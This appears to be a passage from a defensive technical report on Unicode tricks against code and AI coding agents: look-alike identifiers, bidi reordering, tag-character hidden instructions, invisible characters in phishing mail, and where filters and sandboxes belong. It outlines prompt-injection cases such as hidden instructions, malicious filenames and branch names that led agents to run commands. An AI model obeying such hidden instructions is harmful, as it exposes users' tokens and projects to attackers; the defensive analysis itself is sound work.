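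A check for mixed alphabets would miss a word written wholly in the wrong one. For example, an attacker can write "scope" entirely in Cyrillic because each of its letters has a Cyrillic look-alike. Only comparing skeletons will catch this, and whether it does depends on which names the software compares.

Leroy and Davis describe three versions of the comparison. An editor can look for confusable names in the open file or in every file of the project. A compiler can compare each name with the others available at that point in the program, including those from imported libraries. In their example, a C file defines functions whose names look like the standard isspace and exp but are written entirely in Cyrillic. The project-wide check catches the false isspace because another file uses the real one, but it misses the false exp because the real one appears nowhere in the project. The compiler's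 version catches both and avoids false alarms about similar names in unrelated parts of the program, but it is the most complex to build.

Rust's compiler compares all the names within a package, according to Leroy and Davis. A look-alike of hashPassword from another package might escape this comparison if the project never used the real function. rurban's *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39* describes a proposed patch that would add a similar comparison to GNU's C and C++ compiler. The patch computes a skeleton for each new name and warns if a different name already has the same one. This takes more work than checking for mixed alphabets, which usually needs a single lookup.

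The table of look-alikes has gaps as well. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo reports finding 793 missing characters by comparing how characters look in different fonts. Almost half resemble l, i or j, which are little more than a vertical stroke. Some come from scripts that hardly anyone uses in code, such as ancient Nabataean, and a project can exclude those scripts by using the Unicode Consortium's list of recommended characters. The list leaves out rare scripts, private-use characters and invisible characters, but it includes ordinary Cyrillic, so a project still needs the skeleton as well.

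The table also includes pairs that most readers could tell apart. The Cyrillic п counts as a look-alike of the Latin n, yet paultendo found them identical in only 3 of 60 fonts. The skeleton gives this pair the same weight as the two o's. A measure of visual similarity would be more precise, but the Consortium chose the simpler method because it takes much less computation.

Developers should not run NFKC before computing a skeleton. paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* gives the example of the old long s, ſ. It looks like f, so confusables.txt maps it to f, but NFKC converts it to s, the letter it stands for. If NFKC runs first, the software misses the resemblance to f. In a later post, paultendo noted that the official skeleton never uses NFKC and that most implementations follow it, so this mistake is probably uncommon.

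### Reordered code without a ban on Hebrew

Rust responded to Trojan Source by rejecting unescaped bidi controls. Leroy and Davis recommend against a general ban, partly because people need the controls to correctly display text that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts, and partly because a ban wouldn't end the problem. In one of their examples, which has no control characters, an Ada loop appears to go through the Hebrew alphabet from first letter to last. The display algorithm has swapped the two letters, so the real range runs backwards and the loop never runs. In another, a line of Rust seems to shift a number's digits to the right but shifts them to the left. It uses right-to-left marks, which Rust permits between the parts of a statement.

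Their preferred solution is for editors to display each part of a statement in its proper place and apply right-to-left order only within that part. Code also appears in emails, terminals and other places that don't parse it, so they also provide a conversion procedure. It deletes unnecessary direction marks between the parts of a statement and adds marks where a Hebrew or Arabic word would otherwise disrupt the order of the surrounding text. If a comment leaves a bidi control open, the procedure closes it before any more code on the same line. If a string leaves one open and the line can't be converted safely, the procedure reports an error.

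A project can require this conversion before it accepts a change. The conversion should stop Trojan Source attacks that depend on a comment or string affecting the code beside it, though Leroy and Davis don't report a test against them. For a project with no right-to-left text, Rust's ban is simpler and has almost no downside. A project with Hebrew comments has more to gain from the conversion, if its programming language allows the extra marks.

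The same guidance covers comments that seem to end early. An attacker can put a look-alike of the closing marker inside a comment, so that the text after it appears to be active code. Leroy and Davis recommend a warning whenever a comment contains something that could be confused with its closing marker. They don't recommend a similar warning for quoted strings, because curly quotation marks are so common in them that it would fire constantly.

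### Rejecting, deleting or revealing characters

Once a program finds a suspicious character, it can refuse the text, delete the character or replace it with something visible.

Refusing input that contains invisible characters preserves the evidence and leaves the original file intact. This suits filenames and branch names, which rarely need such characters and which the author can change. But in prose, a rule against every default ignorable character would reject many emoji and ordinary Persian documents. Developers can set up refusal in AWS's Bedrock service by describing the forbidden text in writing and giving some examples. This feature can block or detect a message but can't clean it, and AWS advises developers to test it on their usual traffic for false alarms.

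Deleting invisible characters lets the agent continue, but it can change or misspell words in some languages. In a Persian example from the Unicode Consortium, the same letters mean "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" also needs a non-joiner to be spelled correctly, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner. Deleting joiners also breaks up emoji made from several symbols.

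A filter can avoid much of this damage by checking the neighbouring characters. The Unicode Consortium has rules that accept a non-joiner where it separates letters that would otherwise connect, and joiners in certain combinations of Indic consonants. A non-joiner between two Latin letters fails these rules, so the filter can remove it and keep the Persian one. The rules aren't perfect, because most of the sequences they permit in Tamil look the same with or without the joiner. Tag characters are easier to filter, because a filter can accept them in the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales and remove them elsewhere.

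Deleting characters is especially risky when an agent edits files. If the harness removes characters when the agent reads a file, and the agent later rewrites that file, the original characters are lost. If the harness removes characters from a filename, the agent may request a file that doesn't exist. Worse, deleting a zero-width space from one filename can produce the name of another file, which the agent may then edit by mistake.

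A harness can avoid these losses by showing each suspicious character as a code point, such as U+200B, and linking to the original text. The model and the user then receive the same warning. However, a model that knows the encoding could still read a hidden instruction from a row of visible code points. In Graves's experiment, models followed far more hidden instructions when the prompt identified the characters, which gives some reason for concern. For tag characters outside a flag emoji, it is probably safer for the harness to remove the hidden text and show a short notice than to transcribe it in full, since the user can still inspect the original.

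### When one pass is not enough

A filter can create the characters it was written to remove, a flaw AWS found in a widely suggested filter for Java. Java stores many characters, including all the tag characters, as two halves called surrogates. In malformed text, a complete tag character may sit between two unmatched halves. When the filter deletes the complete character, the unmatched halves join to form a new tag character at a point the filter has already moved past.

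AWS recommends repeating the filter until nothing changes, and also deleting unmatched halves. Deleting them would be enough here, because no halves would be left to join, but repeating the filter protects against mistakes in the first pass. Python doesn't join halves this way, so a single pass works there. AWS still removes unmatched halves in Python because many models can join them.

AWS's Java example needs correcting before use because it deletes some legitimate characters. When it looks for unmatched surrogates, it checks only the last 16 bits of each code point, so it also removes characters whose last 16 bits match a surrogate's. These include rare Chinese characters and many of the symbols in Sutton SignWriting, a system for writing sign languages.

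The same principle applies to a program with several filters. If one deletes invisible characters and another searches for forbidden words, the search must run second because the deletion may put a forbidden word back together. AWS acknowledges that someone could still use the model to get around its filter, but only with text that is no longer hidden. It recommends keeping other defences against prompt injection in place.

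### Evidence from phishing mail

Large-scale evidence on detecting tag characters comes from email. In September 2026 Microsoft published its study of the phishing campaign that split words such as "funding" with a tag character. The busiest day was 26 February, with 2.37 million messages. The senders used the technique on weekdays for about three months and largely dropped it after 15 May. The wider campaign began before they adopted it and continued afterwards.

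Microsoft found the messages with a rule meant to detect hidden instructions for AI systems. The first version flagged any tag character, so it kept catching the three British flags. After Microsoft excluded those, most of the remaining messages were still harmless and came from email-security systems, mailbox providers and researchers. When the campaign started, it accounted for about 96% of flagged messages. False alarms became a minority because there was suddenly much more abuse to find.

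Code repositories look more like the quiet period, since searches by GitHub and by Nakibly and Babo found mostly harmless characters. A project that blocks every file with invisible Unicode will mostly inconvenience honest contributors, though the total burden may be small because few README files contain invisible characters.

Microsoft's advice is to "normalize before you match", where "normalize" includes deleting invisible characters. NFC or NFKC alone would not remove tag characters. Microsoft also recommends treating invisible characters as a warning sign, so a filter should record their presence before deleting them. Emails should be cleaned the same way before they reach an AI assistant.

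There is less evidence on whether attacks succeed after filtering. ActiveCampaign, the legitimate marketing platform the criminals used to send their mail, told Microsoft that in its tests, its checks gave a message the same verdict with or without invisible characters, but it provided no figures. The coding agent Amp apparently stopped the demonstrated attack by cleaning its input, but nobody appears to have published success rates for the same agent with and without a Unicode filter.

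Microsoft can also take a picture of a message and extract its words, which recovers what a person would see. This works well for emails meant to persuade a person, but for a coding agent it would miss the hidden instruction entirely and show Trojan Source code in the wrong order. A harness could, however, compare the extracted text with the stored text and flag any difference for review.

### Where to put the checks

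A check on proposed changes can stop a deceptive character before it enters the project. It can compare a new filename with all existing ones, apply stricter rules to AGENTS.md than to a Persian translation file, and let a maintainer approve exceptions. But it won't examine a file that arrives by another route, such as a download. The check must also handle filenames safely, which Datadog's workflow failed to do.

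Compilers can determine where a comment ends and which functions a name could refer to better than any general filter can, so they are the best place for warnings about look-alike functions. Leroy and Davis recommend giving these warnings while someone is writing the code, or at the latest during compilation, because a programmer who has mistyped a letter will otherwise get errors that make no sense. However, compilers don't normally process Markdown instruction files, and an agent may act on a source file before anyone compiles it.

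The harness is the best place to set a separate rule for each kind of text, because it can distinguish branch names, source files and command output. It also receives files that never went through a project's checks. It can keep source code exactly as stored, refuse control characters in names, and remove stray tag characters from web pages. But every harness maker must write and maintain these rules, and a rule can easily be incomplete, as Cursor's two attempts to protect its settings file show.

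A filter in the model's API would protect users of every harness. It would have less context than a filter in the harness, though, because one prompt may contain a filename, a Persian sentence and a program. The API could sensibly remove tag characters outside valid flag emoji. Applying NFKC_Casefold there would do damage, because an agent could no longer distinguish Notes.txt from notes.txt or copy many strings exactly.

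The tokenizer is the least suitable place for heavy cleaning. Its rules apply to everything the model reads, including code that depends on exact spacing, and a user can't make an exception for one file. Developers might safely build a narrow rule about tag characters into the tokenizer, but the same rule would be easier to change in the API.

### Limiting the damage when a filter fails

No character filter can detect every harmful instruction, since an attacker can use plain English. The harness must therefore restrict what an agent can do after it has been fooled. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and websites it can reach.

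The Codex branch-name attack shows that isolation alone isn't enough, because the container held a GitHub token and could contact outside websites. A safer sandbox would limit the agent's token to one repository, or keep the token outside and let a separate program perform approved actions. It would also block unfamiliar web addresses. Either protecting the token or blocking those addresses would have reduced the harm even if the faulty command still ran.

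Limited permissions protected Datadog's main branch, and that protection did not depend on detecting the malicious filename. But such limits protect the systems around an agent better than they protect its output. In Pillar's demonstration, a sandbox would have contained the agent but would not have stopped the developer from publishing the page with the attacker's script. Restrictions can also make an agent less useful, because many projects need it to download packages or use private data. The most practical approach is to grant access for a particular task and remove it afterwards.

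The table below shows how the main defences perform against each threat. D marks a result that follows from how the defence works, M marks a result that a test or real incident has shown, and I marks an inference. "File checks" means using the operating system to identify which file a path opens.

| Threat | NFC or NFKC | Deleting invisible characters | Skeletons and compiler checks | Argument lists and file checks | Limited permissions and sandboxing |
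|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code reordered with bidi controls | No effect (D) | Removes the controls, but can disturb real right-to-left text (D) | Partial: Solidity's compiler rejected overrides but accepted isolates (M) | No effect (D) | Protects the agent's surroundings, not users of the finished program (I) |
| Function name with a Cyrillic look-alike | No effect (D) | No effect (D) | GNU's compilers rejected the name; Rust's gave a warning (M) | No effect (D) | Protects the agent's surroundings, not users of the finished program (I) |
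| Instruction in tag characters | No effect (D) | Removes the instruction (D); apparently fixed Amp (M) | Little help with Markdown files (I) | No effect (D) | Limits the harm if the agent obeys (I) |
| Word split by an invisible character | No effect (D) | Restores the word (D) | Skeleton matches the ordinary word (D) | No effect (D) | Limits the harm if a filter misses the word (I) |
| Plain English instruction in a filename | No effect (D) | No effect (D) | No effect (D) | No effect (D) | Limits the harm if the agent obeys (I) |
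| Shell command in a file or branch name | No effect on ASCII; NFKC can turn a wide blank into a space (D) | No effect on visible characters (D) | No effect on ASCII commands (D) | Argument lists keep the shell from running it (D) | Protected Datadog's main branch (M) |
| Different spelling of a protected path | Matches different encodings of é, but not different letter case (D) | Helps only if the file system ignores the same characters (D) | Unreliable, since two separate files can have one skeleton (D) | File checks identify an existing file under any spelling (D) | Can block writing to the protected folder (I) |
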